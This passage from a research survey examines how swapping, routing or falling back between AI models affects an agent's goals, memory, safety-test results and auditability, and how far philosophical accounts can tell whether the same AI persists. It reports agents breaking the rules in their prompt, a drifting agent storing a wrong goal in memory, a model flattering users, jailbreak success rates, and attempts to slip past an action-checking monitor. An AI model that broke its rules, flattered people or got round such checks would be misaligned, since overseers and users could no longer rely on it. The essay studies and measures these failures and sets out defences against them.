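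Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, come closer to testing a handoff. They gave 23 models the history of one long session from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and then asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. A model that would say in a new chat that it has no preferences might, after the session, name Python and praise its quick feedback. The study scored how closely models kept to their usual assistant manner on a scale from 0 to 3, and 17 of the 23 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the session than after meaningless filler of the same length.

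Ding and colleagues restored that manner in nearly all the models they tried by inserting one short exchange containing a reminder of the assistant's identity and an example of the desired answer. The note in Kang and colleagues' experiment contained no example, which might explain why it did not help, but the two experiments also measured different things. A new preference for Python is a change of manner, and a model can express it while still following every rule.

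### The agent as identity, memory and code

Many engineers who build agents treat the model as a replaceable part. Zhao and Zhao give a careful version of this view in their September 2026 design, RIPA (Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents), in which the agent consists only of its identity record, memory and code.

To move an agent, the operator stops the old copy from accepting work and saves its state. The new system checks the saved files, connects the new model and services, loads the identity and memory, and verifies them before resuming. The design requires that the identity record, code and memory keep a traceable line of descent, and that only one copy have the authority to continue the agent's work. Two copies with identical memories could answer every question about their past the same way, but if both resumed, both might pay the same invoice.

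Zhao and Zhao moved their agent from Codex to Claude, from a laptop to a desktop and back, and from Slack to Telegram. All 22 of its old task numbers survived. In a second study, researchers moved five tasks from Codex to another assistant, Muse, and back, and each finished on the first attempt. When they killed a Muse process midway through a further task, a new process completed the task once, and the system rejected a reply addressed to the old process. The tasks were simple sums, and a person relayed messages to Muse.

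These are good tests of whether work can continue after a swap. Kang and colleagues' agents would have counted as continuous under a similar standard, because they kept the same persona, memory and rules. But replacing GLM with Gemma changed how often they obeyed those rules. Zhao and Zhao accept this possibility, since they treat continuity of the system and similarity of behaviour as separate questions.

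Their design offers some protection against inherited drift. It starts a new session after a move and treats the old transcript as evidence from which the system selects facts, commitments and pending work. In Menon and colleagues' experiments, the drift passed through the full transcript, which the new model would not receive here. However, a drifting agent could write into memory that the fund now puts the environment first, and a perfect copy of that memory would preserve the mistake.

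*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) also places identity outside the weights, for robots that keep learning. It defines a robot's identity by a signed document that sets out what the robot is for, what it may not do and which permissions it has. The robot may learn new skills, but wider permissions or a new model supplier require the operator's signature.

The researchers enforce the document with software that inspects each proposed action, because their attempts to teach models the rules went poorly. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made sensible choices whether or not they had been taught the operator's rule, and gave identical answers to a 24-item test. An operator who swapped one for the other might conclude that the rule had survived, although both models made sensible choices without it. GLM and DeepSeek may have looked alike in Kang and colleagues' test for a similar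 reason.

A check outside the model can survive any swap. For the potter, it could be a few lines of code that hold back every email containing a delivery date, whichever model wrote it. In a software test, Qin and colleagues' best version, which tracked what an action touched, stopped all 32 attempts to get around it, while a check based only on the names of actions let 75% through. This works for limits that software can recognise, but not for a goal like "sell the autumn stock". No one has a reliable check of this kind for unrestricted actions.

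### Which memories survive an upgrade

Zhao and Zhao's view also depends on the new model being able to use the old memory. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each and used random codes as answers, so the models could not know them from training. Each model stored the histories both as free-form notes and as records with fixed fields, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date. Each model then answered questions using its own stored memory and the other model's. The test measures recall of facts and does not cover goals or rules.

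| Memory | Written by | Correct answers, read by Llama | Correct answers, read by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Fixed records | Llama | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Fixed records | Qwen | 84.5% | 98.8% |
| Full transcript | neither | 71.2% | 91.0% |

Goyal and Ray found that Qwen scored 13.3 points lower when it inherited Llama's notes than when it used its own, while Llama scored 9.9 points higher with Qwen's notes than with its own. These differences were mostly due to what the notes left out. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes retained 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's retained 64.5%.

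For someone using the agent, the more natural comparison keeps the memory fixed and changes the model that reads it. Replacing Llama with Qwen while keeping Llama's notes lowers accuracy from 37.6% to 33.9%, and replacing Qwen with Llama while keeping Qwen's notes makes almost no difference. Most of the weakness is in the notes, whichever model reads them. With fixed records, by contrast, changing the model that wrote them made almost no difference, an average of 0.04 points, but replacing Qwen with Llama would still lower the score by about 14 points because Llama was worse at using them. Memory that is "portable" in this sense does not guarantee that the agent remembers equally well after a swap.

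Goyal and Ray also designed the fields in their fixed records to fit the questions, an advantage that real products may lack. A deadline fits easily in a field, but it is harder to design one for the potter's dislike of pushy sales emails, which a model would probably put in a note, perhaps as "prefers polite emails". An agent may also break a rule that has been perfectly preserved, as Kang and colleagues' agents sometimes did with the rules in their prompt.

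Memory can also fail before the new model reads it. Many products search their stored text with a separate model that turns passages into lists of numbers. When Goyal and Ray upgraded this search model, accuracy rose by 11.9 points if they rebuilt the whole index but only 5.0 if they rebuilt half of it, and the system produced no error message.

Bad notes are hard to repair without the original history. Rewriting the notes alone did not restore 90% of the new model's normal performance in any of the 48 cases. With the full history, Qwen reached that level in 34 cases, at a typical cost of about 76 cents, while Llama ran out of output space every time. Companies therefore have a reason to keep old transcripts, even though loading one into a new model's conversation can pass on the drift that Menon and colleagues found. A company could store the transcripts separately and use them only to rebuild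 the memory, but the model rebuilding it would still have to read them.

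## What tests and audits establish when the model can change

The researchers in those experiments always knew which model was running. A company has to judge the safety of several models offered under one name, and its customers may not know when a model has changed. The company can test each model before release, but customers can usually judge a model only by its answers.

### Testing the parts and testing the product

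AI companies publish the results of their safety tests in system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 covers the product's models separately. Most of the results are for the fast model, gpt-5-main, and the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, with a few tables for the smaller models in an appendix. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests for gpt-5-thinking-pro, because that setting uses the same weights as gpt-5-thinking with extra computation. It did measure the setting's biological capabilities.

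Test results can differ widely between models. In one test, OpenAI combined forbidden requests with known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. On requests about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking gave an unsafe answer 0.5% of the time and gpt-5-main 6.6%. A small model can also outperform a larger one on some tasks. In simulated attacks on computer networks, gpt-5-thinking-mini completed one exercise without hints in 2 of 30 attempts, while gpt-5-thinking never completed it. A user who ran out of messages could therefore move to a model that was slightly better at this kind of hacking.

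OpenAI also had outside testers attack the finished product, ChatGPT. Two groups spent two weeks looking for ways to slip malicious instructions in through connected services and reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable. Such tests can reveal weaknesses that no single model has, but they don't show how often an ordinary user would get an unsafe answer, and the card gives failure rates for each model separately.

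OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra powers only ChatGPT's Pro setting, so these results describe a part of the product that many people never use. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified in it that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Anthropic came closer to testing the whole product with Claude Fable 5. It states in the card whether each test used Mythos 5, which shows what the weights can do without the extra safeguards, or Fable 5, the public version with those safeguards. For its main alignment audit, Anthropic ran about 2,900 sessions in which an AI investigator tried to draw bad behaviour out of Mythos 5 and another model scored the results. Anthropic inferred in its launch announcement that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying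 model was the same. This inference covers the replies that Fable writes itself, but not those from Opus 4.8, the fallback model, which Anthropic tested separately.

Anthropic also investigated Fable 5 with the safeguards on. But the scores from its main audit don't measure how often the model fails in everyday use. They depend on the audit's scenarios, many of which Anthropic chose because they were difficult or unusual. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models.

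Independent testers of Fable 5 had to decide how to score tasks that fell back to another model, Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index. Artificial Analysis included Opus's answers in Fable's score. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included answers from Opus and one that counted every refusal by Fable as a failure.

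Counting Opus's answers barely changed the overall Vals score, which was 75.14% with them and 74.92% without. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, excluding them lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, so Opus had supplied about 40% of the correct answers. The higher figure measures the performance customers will get from the product, and the lower one measures how much of it came from Fable's weights.

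### Combining the failure rates

Suppose a fast model writes 80% of a product's replies, a reasoning model 15% and a mini model 5%. They give unsafe answers 0.1%, 0.5% and 2% of the time. If w is a model's share of the replies and f is its failure rate, then

overall failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃

= 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 2%

= 0.08% + 0.075% + 0.1% = 0.255%.

The mini model writes 5% of replies but produces 39% of the unsafe ones. If more users reach their limits and the mini model's share of replies doubles, with the fast model's share falling by the same amount, the overall rate of unsafe replies rises to 0.35%, even though none of the models has changed.

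Publishing the failure rates without the share of requests each model answers therefore leaves out half of the calculation. A company can also change those shares by adjusting its safety checks. Anthropic, for example, loosened the checks between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, so Fable now answers some requests that would previously have gone to Opus.

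The average failure rate is most misleading when the router sorts messages by content. Suppose the model with the 2% failure rate answers every question about medicines and nothing else. Someone who asks only about medicines then faces a failure rate nearly eight times the average of 0.255%, while someone who never asks about them faces a rate of about 0.16%.

The calculation also goes wrong if the company measures the failure rates on the wrong messages. Take a test in which 90% of the questions are easy and 10% are hard:

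| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model's failure rate | 0.1% | 4% | 0.49% |
| Reasoning model's failure rate | 0.1% | 1% | 0.19% |

A good router sends easy questions to the fast model and hard ones to the reasoning model. Weighting each model's failure rate on the whole test by its share of the questions, 90% for the fast model and 10% for the reasoning model, gives an estimated failure rate of 0.46%. The product's actual failure rate is only 0.19%, because the fast model doesn't receive the hard questions. If the router instead sent hard questions to the fast model and easy ones to the reasoning model, the same calculation would give 0.22%, but the actual rate would be 0.49%.

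A company can avoid this error by sending a realistic mix of messages through the finished product with the router on. The mix should include long conversations, since a model can behave differently when another model wrote the earlier replies.

### Detecting a change from outside

A customer who suspects a change has to judge from the product's answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a hypothesis test of whether the answers follow the same probability distribution as the advertised model's or differ for at least some questions. Whoever runs the test needs access to a genuine copy of the advertised model for comparison. A good test rarely flags an honest provider, rarely misses a real substitution and does not need too many questions.

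Comparing single answers does not work for detecting a model swap, because models choose words partly at random. Cai and colleagues tried removing this randomness for two small models. On 100 questions, the answers from commercial services still never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

Model Equality Testing, a method by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, compares groups of answers instead. It is a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of data could have come from the same source:

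1. Send the same prompts to the product and to the genuine model, with the same settings, and collect many answers from each.
2. Measure how alike two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same token.
3. Average this similarity within each group and between the two groups.
4. Add the two within-group averages and subtract twice the between-group average. The result is the gap.
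5. Shuffle the answers between the groups at random, perhaps 1,000 times, and calculate the gap again each time.

For example, two answers from the same group might share 6 tokens on average, while two answers from different groups share 4. The gap is then 6 + 6 − 2 × 4 = 4. If only 20 of the 1,000 shuffles produce a gap of 4 or more, a gap that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.02), and the auditor can conclude that the two sources differ.

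The test is worse at detecting small or occasional changes. Cai and colleagues tried it on models whose weights had been rounded to save money. With smaller models, it usually did little better than chance. With larger ones, it did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from the rounded copy. Honest providers can also fail the test, because different software running the same weights can produce noticeably different answers.

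Log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token, give a stronger signal and are sensitive even to small changes in the weights. But the auditor needs the genuine weights to compute log probabilities for comparison, and the provider has to disclose its own. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025 OpenAI disclosed them for the 20 most likely tokens at each step and Anthropic did not disclose them.

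### Looking for the unusual answers

In October 2026, Haocheng Mei, Yuchuan Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, presented a test for services that use another model only some of the time. The auditor needs only the text of the answers, but must have a copy of the advertised model. That copy can calculate how surprising each answer would be if it had written the answer itself:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

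If an answer's total surprise is 58 units and the model's own answers would average 40 with a standard deviation of 5, then z is 3.6.

Honest providers can also produce odd scores because they choose different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Such settings usually shift all the scores together, whereas occasional use of another model adds individual answers that stand out. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the batch's scores center on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3.

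Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 set-ups to decide how many unusual answers to allow. The limit was 5 to 8 out of 200 answers, depending on the test, and they flagged any service that exceeded it. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons.

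The hardest substitute to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, the release before the advertised Qwen3.8-27B. When the older model wrote 10% of the short answers, the test detected the substitution 33% or 42% of the time, depending on which service supplied that model. With long answers from one of those services, the test detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the older model wrote a quarter of the answers. A provider that moves an alias normally replaces the model for every request, which should be easier to notice, but neighbouring versions can evidently write very similar text.

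API-TAIL also flagged the Qwen developer's own service 27% of the time on short answers before Mei and colleagues accounted for settings that penalize a model for repeating itself. An auditor has to run the advertised model to use the test, so it works for open-weight models such as Qwen and Gemma but not for GPT or Claude.

### When the new model writes like the old one

An auditor can train a classifier to recognise a closed model's writing. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (November 2026), Tian tested how well this works when another model takes over partway through a conversation, with resellers of AI services in mind. In each eight-turn conversation, the advertised model wrote the first four replies and another model wrote the rest. The 200 conversations began with real users' requests, and a small model wrote the later user messages in advance, so every model received the same messages.

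The classifier had learned to tell 11 models apart. It flagged the fifth reply if about 95% of the advertised model's own replies looked more like that model's writing. The table shows the share of the other model's replies that the classifier flagged.

| Advertised model and replacement | Replacement wrote every reply | After a handoff | After a handoff, with a retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
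| Claude Sonnet 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, MiniMax M3 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, MiniMax M3 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

When Haiku took over a conversation after Sonnet had written the first half, the classifier missed nearly half of Haiku's replies. The effect depended on the models involved, and was much smaller when DeepSeek or Luna took over from Sol. Training the classifier on conversations with a handoff helped most when it had already seen the replacement model. The extra training did not help with the pair of Sonnet and MiniMax, and MiniMax was not among the 11 models the classifier had seen.

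Tian found that the new model was mainly picking up the earlier model's style. Across ten pairs, the handoff multiplied the classifier's odds for the earlier model by about 680 on average (6.5 on the logarithmic scale Tian used). Having other models paraphrase the old replies removed between two fifths and two thirds of this effect. When a third model rewrote them in its own style, the new replies moved towards that model instead.

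The new model was not simply copying phrases from the history. Only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in DeepSeek's replies came from it, and excluding them did not change the result. The influence was still strong six turns after the handoff. Using only the new replies, Tian identified which of ten models had written the history with 30% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance.

Some models were harder to influence. When an open-weight model wrote the first half, Sol's style moved towards that model's by only 0.21 on the same scale, and Sonnet's moved by 3.98. Open-weight models that took over from others moved by 6.8 to 12.9.

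### Honest models that fail the test

An auditor can avoid the problem of style by asking for a coin flip or a random digit. Models strongly favor certain answers even to these questions, which exposed every replacement in Tian's tests, including after a handoff. But a long conversation also changes which answers a model favors, even if it hasn't been replaced. When asked for a random digit, Gemma 3 27B gave 3 in 94% of fresh conversations and 7 in 77% of long ones. Haiku settled on 37 when asked for a random integer.

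An auditor who used fresh conversations as the reference would have falsely reported a model swap in every long conversation with Gemma and in 28% of those with Sonnet. With the same reference, Model Equality Testing also rejected the genuine model in 55% to 100% of attempts for each of the nine models Tian tried.

Questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, such as the boiling points of obscure substances, worked better. Using its own method to set the threshold, one such test flagged 97% of sessions in which the model had been replaced and 3% of those in which it had not. However, the test needs questions that the model answers consistently, and Tian found only six for one of the three models.

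### Comparing answers to the same conversation

Tian's solution, called LINEUP, is to give the genuine model the same history. The auditor sends the conversation so far to the official service several times, collects its replies, and places the suspect reply among them as if in a police lineup. A classifier then scores how much each reply resembles the advertised model's writing. The position of the suspect reply gives a number u:

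u = (L + V × (E + 1)) / (m + 1).

Here m is the number of official replies, L is how many of them score lower than the suspect reply, E is how many tie with it, and V is a random number between 0 and 1. With four official replies and no ties, u is between 0 and 0.2 if the suspect reply scores lowest, and between 0.2 and 0.4 if it scores second lowest.

If the service is honest, all five replies come from the same model reading the same conversation. The suspect reply is then equally likely to take any of the five places, so u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is true even with a bad classifier, which makes the test miss more replacements but doesn't raise its false alarm rate.

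A single turn proves little, because an honest reply comes last one time in five. LINEUP therefore combines several turns:

total = −2 × (ln u₁ + ln u₂ + … + ln u_k).

If the suspect reply comes last in four turns and u is 0.1 each time, the total is about 18.4. An honest service would produce a total above 15.5 only 5% of the time, so the auditor rejects this one.

Tian tested LINEUP on Sonnet and Sol, with three possible replacements for each, and set the hypotheses before generating the conversations. After four audited turns, LINEUP had detected 81% of the conversations in which the model was replaced and falsely flagged 5.6% of those in which it wasn't. The four turns required 16 extra requests, which cost about 45 cents for Sonnet. The detection rate ranged from 57% when MiniMax replaced Sol to 97% when DeepSeek or Luna did.

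An ordinary classifier did almost as well (0.77) when Tian set its cutoff using honest conversations from the same period and setup. Auditors rarely have such conversations, and LINEUP does not need them. A variant that compared the replies in more detail caught every replacement after four turns and raised false alarms in 5% of honest conversations.

In an earlier run, however, Tian collected the official replies two to four days after the suspect ones, and LINEUP flagged 3 of 24 honest Sonnet conversations. Tian attributes these false positives to the delay, since providers change how they serve their models, but the run also used a different level of reasoning.

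LINEUP can therefore reveal that a reseller is not serving the same Claude as Anthropic, but not that Anthropic has silently swapped the model. If Anthropic served new weights under the same name, the suspect replies and the official ones would change together, and the reseller would still pass. To detect that change, an auditor would need replies from before it happened, and a few days may be enough to make old replies unreliable.

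The auditor also has to decide what counts as a change. In Tian's tests on open-weight models, a classifier was mostly unaffected by a new temperature or by rounding the weights to eight bits. A score based on the model's own probabilities flagged the new temperature every time, although the weights were the same. The classifier is better for finding out roughly which model is answering, and the score is better for checking that a provider has kept to an exact configuration.

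### Asking the model who it is

Asking a model for its name doesn't establish which model is running. In Tian's tests, DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations. A model can't inspect its own weights, so it gives a name that it learned in training or read in its instructions. When the instructions contained the advertised model's name, every replacement gave that name.

Even a model's truthful answers about itself are too vague. Cai and colleagues asked several models about themselves 500 times each. The models could often name their family and developer, but they answered correctly less than 5% of the time when asked about their size or whether their weights had been rounded. A customer who wants to know whether one Gemma model has replaced another learns little from hearing that it is Gemma. Asking a model about itself is a poor substitute for testing its behavior, as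 is relying on an agent's promises to follow its rules.

### A record for each reply

The provider can record which model wrote each reply. For example, Anthropic says that when a request moves from Fable 5 to another model, developers who have turned on automatic fallback can see the switch in the response.

In Claude Code, the switch appeared in a separate log entry, not in the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that testers therefore had to search the logs to tell Fable's work from Opus's.

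Such a record would be most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose the potter's email program promises a customer a delivery date, despite the rule against it, and the pots arrive after the wedding. If the record names the version, an investigator can give that version the same conversation 100 times. If it makes the promise in 30 of them, it will probably do so again with other customers. If it never makes the promise, the investigator can look for a fault or a difference in the instructions. Without a record, the investigator has to try every model that might have answered, and the provider may already have retired the right one.

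The investigator also needs to know which model wrote each of the earlier replies, because the model that made the promise may have followed an example in an earlier model's reply. Replacing only the model that made the promise would then leave the cause in the conversation.

Records from many conversations can show which models a product's failures come from. With the shares and failure rates in the earlier example, 20,000 replies would include 51 unsafe ones. The fast model would have written 16 of them, the reasoning model 15 and the mini model 20, although the mini model wrote only 1,000 replies. These records would let a company work on the mini model first. Otherwise it would know only that 0.255% of its replies are unsafe.

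A product name does not identify a model precisely enough, since "GPT-4o" referred to several sets of weights in its first year. Cai and colleagues want providers to disclose the exact version and how they have rounded its weights. An investigator would also need the instructions and settings, and the reason for any fallback to another model.

Customers would still have to take the provider's word for what the record contains. Cai and colleagues consider hardware the most robust solution. Some recent chips can run a model in a protected area and issue a signed statement of the code and weights loaded there, which a customer can compare with a published fingerprint of the model. In a test with a small model, the protection reduced the chip's output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with one. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider has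 to agree to offer the check.

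## Competing answers to what counts as the same AI

A complete record would show the potter which model wrote each reply, but she could still ask whether she had been talking to one AI or several. The answer matters for arguments about lasting goals, because a goal can last only as long as its bearer, the thing that has it. The bearer could be the weights, a single conversation, the character the user meets, a family of model versions, or the whole system with its memory.

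Two cases show how these candidates differ. In one, a router sends the potter's messages alternately to a fast model and a reasoning model. In the other, the company permanently replaces the fast model with a new version, which takes over both her old and new chats. The table lists the conversation twice because philosophers disagree about whether the same model must be used throughout it.

| Candidate bearer | A router alternates between two models | A new version permanently replaces the old one |
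|---|---|---|
| Weights | Two bearers take turns | A different bearer takes over |
| Conversation, while one model runs it | Two bearers, one per model | The bearer in each open chat ends |
| Conversation, whichever model runs it | One bearer | Open chats keep their bearers |
| Character | One, if both models can play it | The same one, if the new model can play it |
| Family of versions | One, if both models belong to it | The same one |
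| Whole system with its memory | One | The same one, if its records carry over |

### The weights

The weights are the easiest candidate to identify, since a provider can know exactly which ones it ran. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI*, an essay on AI welfare, describes a "Base Model View", which places the subject whose welfare might matter at the level of the base model. If goals were assigned the same way, the potter's chat would alternate between two bearers of goals, and she would share each of them with everyone else who used that model.

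In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that our partner in a conversation is not the model. Beckmann and Butlin list his three reasons: a model is an abstract function, which need not be running anywhere; it stays the same during a conversation, whereas the partner seems to change; and its behaviour varies too much between conversations to fit a single character.

The last reason is weaker for tendencies that training builds in, such as eagerness to please. These show up in most of a model's conversations, so it makes sense to attribute them to the weights. That makes little sense for a wish to keep one potter's workshop open, which would not come up in most of the model's other conversations.

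### The conversation

Many people have written to Chalmers about an AI entity, which he calls Aura, that seemed to emerge over weeks of conversation. He speaks of quasi-desires to avoid having to decide whether Aura really wants anything. A system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour makes sense as an attempt to get something. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Chalmers's example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, which meets this standard.

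Chalmers considered identifying the conversation partner with a virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever hardware. Congdon reports that Chalmers rejected this because a conversation can switch models without seeming to destroy the partner. He instead chose what he calls a thread, a chain of instances that handle successive steps of a conversation. Each instance after the first receives as context the previous instance's conversation history, including the latest message and reply.

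This definition doesn't require I and J to have the same weights. When the reasoning model receives the fast model's history, it becomes the fast model's successor, so all the potter's replies come from one thread. Her old chat also remains the same thread after the permanent swap, but a new chat starts a new thread even if the model hasn't changed. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes Chalmers's comparison with the shopping cart on Amazon's website, which machines around the world jointly run.

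Threads can also branch. In Tian's LINEUP test, several instances reply to the same conversation, and by Chalmers's definition each is a successor of the same earlier instance. If an AI in that conversation had a goal, each of these instances would now be a candidate for having it.

Congdon reads the thread view differently. He counts GPT-5's fast and reasoning models as two threads within one conversation, which doesn't fit the definition he quotes. He also expects that text would stay coherent if GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet alternated at every token, though he hasn't tried it. He concludes that threads, if they exist, exist at the level of single tokens. A thread that lasts for one token is too brief to pursue a goal, so accepting his conclusion means giving up the conversation as a candidate for the bearer of goals.

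Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance and argue that a change of model ends it, even if the conversation continues, because the new model can't use the intermediate results that the old one computed while reading and writing. Their example comes from an experiment in which Claude had to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it". It wrote a line ending in "rabbit", and researchers found that a representation of that word was active before the line began and influenced the words leading up to it. If another model had taken over after the line's first two words, "His hunger", it would have received those words but not the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit".

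Beckmann and Butlin accept that the new model would probably form a similar idea of the topic, but they say many of its other internal states would differ. They describe the switch as a sudden, wholesale replacement of mental states for no rational reason, which they think strongly suggests that one mind has followed another. Their argument assumes that mental states are internal representations. They also grant that brain surgery could conceivably do something similar to a person, and that people could argue over whether the same individual survived.

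In the router case, this gives one mind per model. Beckmann and Butlin think a virtual instance can survive a move to another server, because the same weights reading the same text produce almost the same internal states. By that reasoning, when the router returns to the fast model for the third reply, the model recreates almost the same states it had during the first reply and forms new ones for what the reasoning model wrote. The potter would be dealing with two minds, each with gaps, rather than a new mind for every reply.

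The rabbit example also limits the argument, because only an unwritten plan is lost at the switch. The second model can read and follow a plan that the first model has set out in the conversation.

### The partner as an illusion

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that no lasting conversation partner exists. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his argument that each step in a conversation is a separate processing event and that only a written record connects the steps. Birch compares this to a doctor passing clinical notes to a successor, which does not make the two doctors one person. On his view, users imagine a lasting partner, much as people see intentions in a film of moving triangles.

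Beckmann and Butlin reply that far more than the written record passes from one step to the next, because the model draws on its stored intermediate results. But this reply works only while the model stays the same. A new model has to start from the text, so Birch's argument is hardest to answer when a router switches models.

Birch also points out that many current models send each token through only some of their parts, which he takes as further evidence against a single partner. Beckmann and Butlin have a better answer here. In such models, all tokens share the parts that carry information between them, so choosing among the other parts does not break the connection.

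### The character

Keeling and Street disagree with Birch about where a character is located. They argue that it arises in the exchange between a user and one or more models, as each side predicts the other, rather than inside any model. They rely on interpretationism, the view that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to predict its behaviour. They argue that characters plausibly meet this standard, but they don't try to prove that interpretationism is true.

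In a game of Dungeons & Dragons, the player's wishes predict the Ruthless Queen's behaviour as well as the queen's own wishes do. The player's wishes also explain what happens when the game stops, so the standard gives no reason to add a second mind for the queen. Keeling and Street think an AI character has no equivalent of the player behind it, because several models may be involved and a model's output outside the chat format is hard to explain psychologically.

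The other comparison is with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two users who disagree about whether an assistant will refuse a request can ask it and find out, but two castaways who separately guessed what Wilson wanted would have no way to check.

Keeling and Street say explicitly that a character can continue across different models. They write that this fails only if the new model can't represent the character's mind faithfully and write accordingly. They compare the character to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men take on in turn, though not everyone could fill it. If the potter scolds her assistant for being condescending, it may apologise profusely the next time it slips. A different model can write that apology, provided it has understood the earlier exchange.

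So the potter has one partner in the router case if both models can play the same character, and her old chat can keep its character after the permanent swap. But Keeling and Street's argument covers continuity within a conversation, so it doesn't establish that the assistant in tomorrow's chat is the same one. A character can also end while the weights stay the same, for example if a jailbreak suddenly turns it into something else.

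Whether a new model can play the old character is partly an empirical question. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study by Lu and colleagues, who had three open-weight models from different companies play 275 roles and compared the models' internal activity. In all three, the roles differed most along a scale from ones like teacher and librarian to ones like ghost and demon, and the models placed the roles on it similarly (correlations above 0.92). This suggests that different models contain something like the same helpful assistant. The second-largest difference varied by model, separating informal roles from systematic ones in Gemma and collective roles from individual ones in Qwen and Llama. A new model may therefore reproduce an assistant's broad character more easily than its finer traits.

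Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on how a character persists within one model. They used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into an Aura-like character that claimed to be conscious. They left the text unchanged but edited the stored intermediate results for the model's earlier replies, then asked it ten times who it was. With the edit, the model called itself a "language model" every time, whereas without it, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. On 12 other questions, the edit lowered its average score for Aura-like answers from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

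The stored results had therefore carried part of the character. A different model would have to rebuild Aura from the text. The experiment used only one model, so it does not show whether a different one would do so or go back to being an ordinary assistant.

Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the idea that an AI is a character, but they tie the character to a model. On their instance-persona view, a mind lasts for as long as one model plays one character in one conversation. On their model-persona view, every appearance of a character in the same model belongs to one mind, so someone who lost their account and got the same model to play Aura again would, to some extent, have recovered the old Aura. Both views imply that a permanent version swap ends the mind, even if the new model plays the part perfectly. Keeling and Street would say that the character in an open chat had survived the swap.

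### Recognising a character

Regular users sometimes read an unfamiliar text and think it sounds just like Claude. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) argues that they may be recognising a real character without identifying any individual. Loi compares this to recognising David Gilmour's style in a new guitar solo, where the style is real even if another guitarist is playing.

A character can therefore appear without its bearer, as when a person writing a parody sounds like Claude. It can also disappear while the bearer remains, as when a conversation continues on the same model but stops sounding like Claude. So whether someone recognises the character after a version swap doesn't show whether the bearer survived.

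Loi hypothesizes that users track a real character, and he proposes a test. Researchers would remove the brand name and well-known phrases such as "load-bearing" from texts on unfamiliar tasks, then ask raters who don't know the source of each text which ones are typical of Claude. If the raters could no longer tell, they had probably been relying on a stereotype.

Loi suggests that losing the character may be a real loss for users attached to a companion, even if no AI has ceased to exist. He cites a study of 1,482 public posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o, which found substantial evidence of emotional attachment alongside practical dependence. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* says that earlier conversations can carry over to newer models, although tone and style may change. Such a change could preserve Chalmers's thread but lose the warmth that a user valued in GPT-4o.

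### Families of versions and whole systems

Loi also lists six ways to draw the boundary of an AI, taken from *The Artificial Self* (2026) by Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues. They are the weights, the instance, the collective, the character, the lineage (the family of successive versions) and the situated system (which includes the tools and memory around the model).

A model family could be defined by a shared name or by descent. The fast and reasoning models of August 2025 were both called GPT-5, but OpenAI presented them as successors to different models. The potter's router would therefore be alternating within a single family if a shared name is enough, but between two families if descent is required.

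A model family continues almost by definition when the next version permanently replaces the current one, so treating the family as the persistent AI gives a stable but uninformative answer. GPT-4o was still called GPT-4o after an April 2025 update led it to flatter people, so the family's persistence doesn't show whether its goals stayed the same.

Zhao and Zhao's preferred candidate, the whole system, has the same problem. Their definition works well for deciding which copy may finish a task or use a password. But under it, both of the potter's cases involve one continuing agent, no matter how the agent's tendencies change.

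### Grouping AIs by their goals

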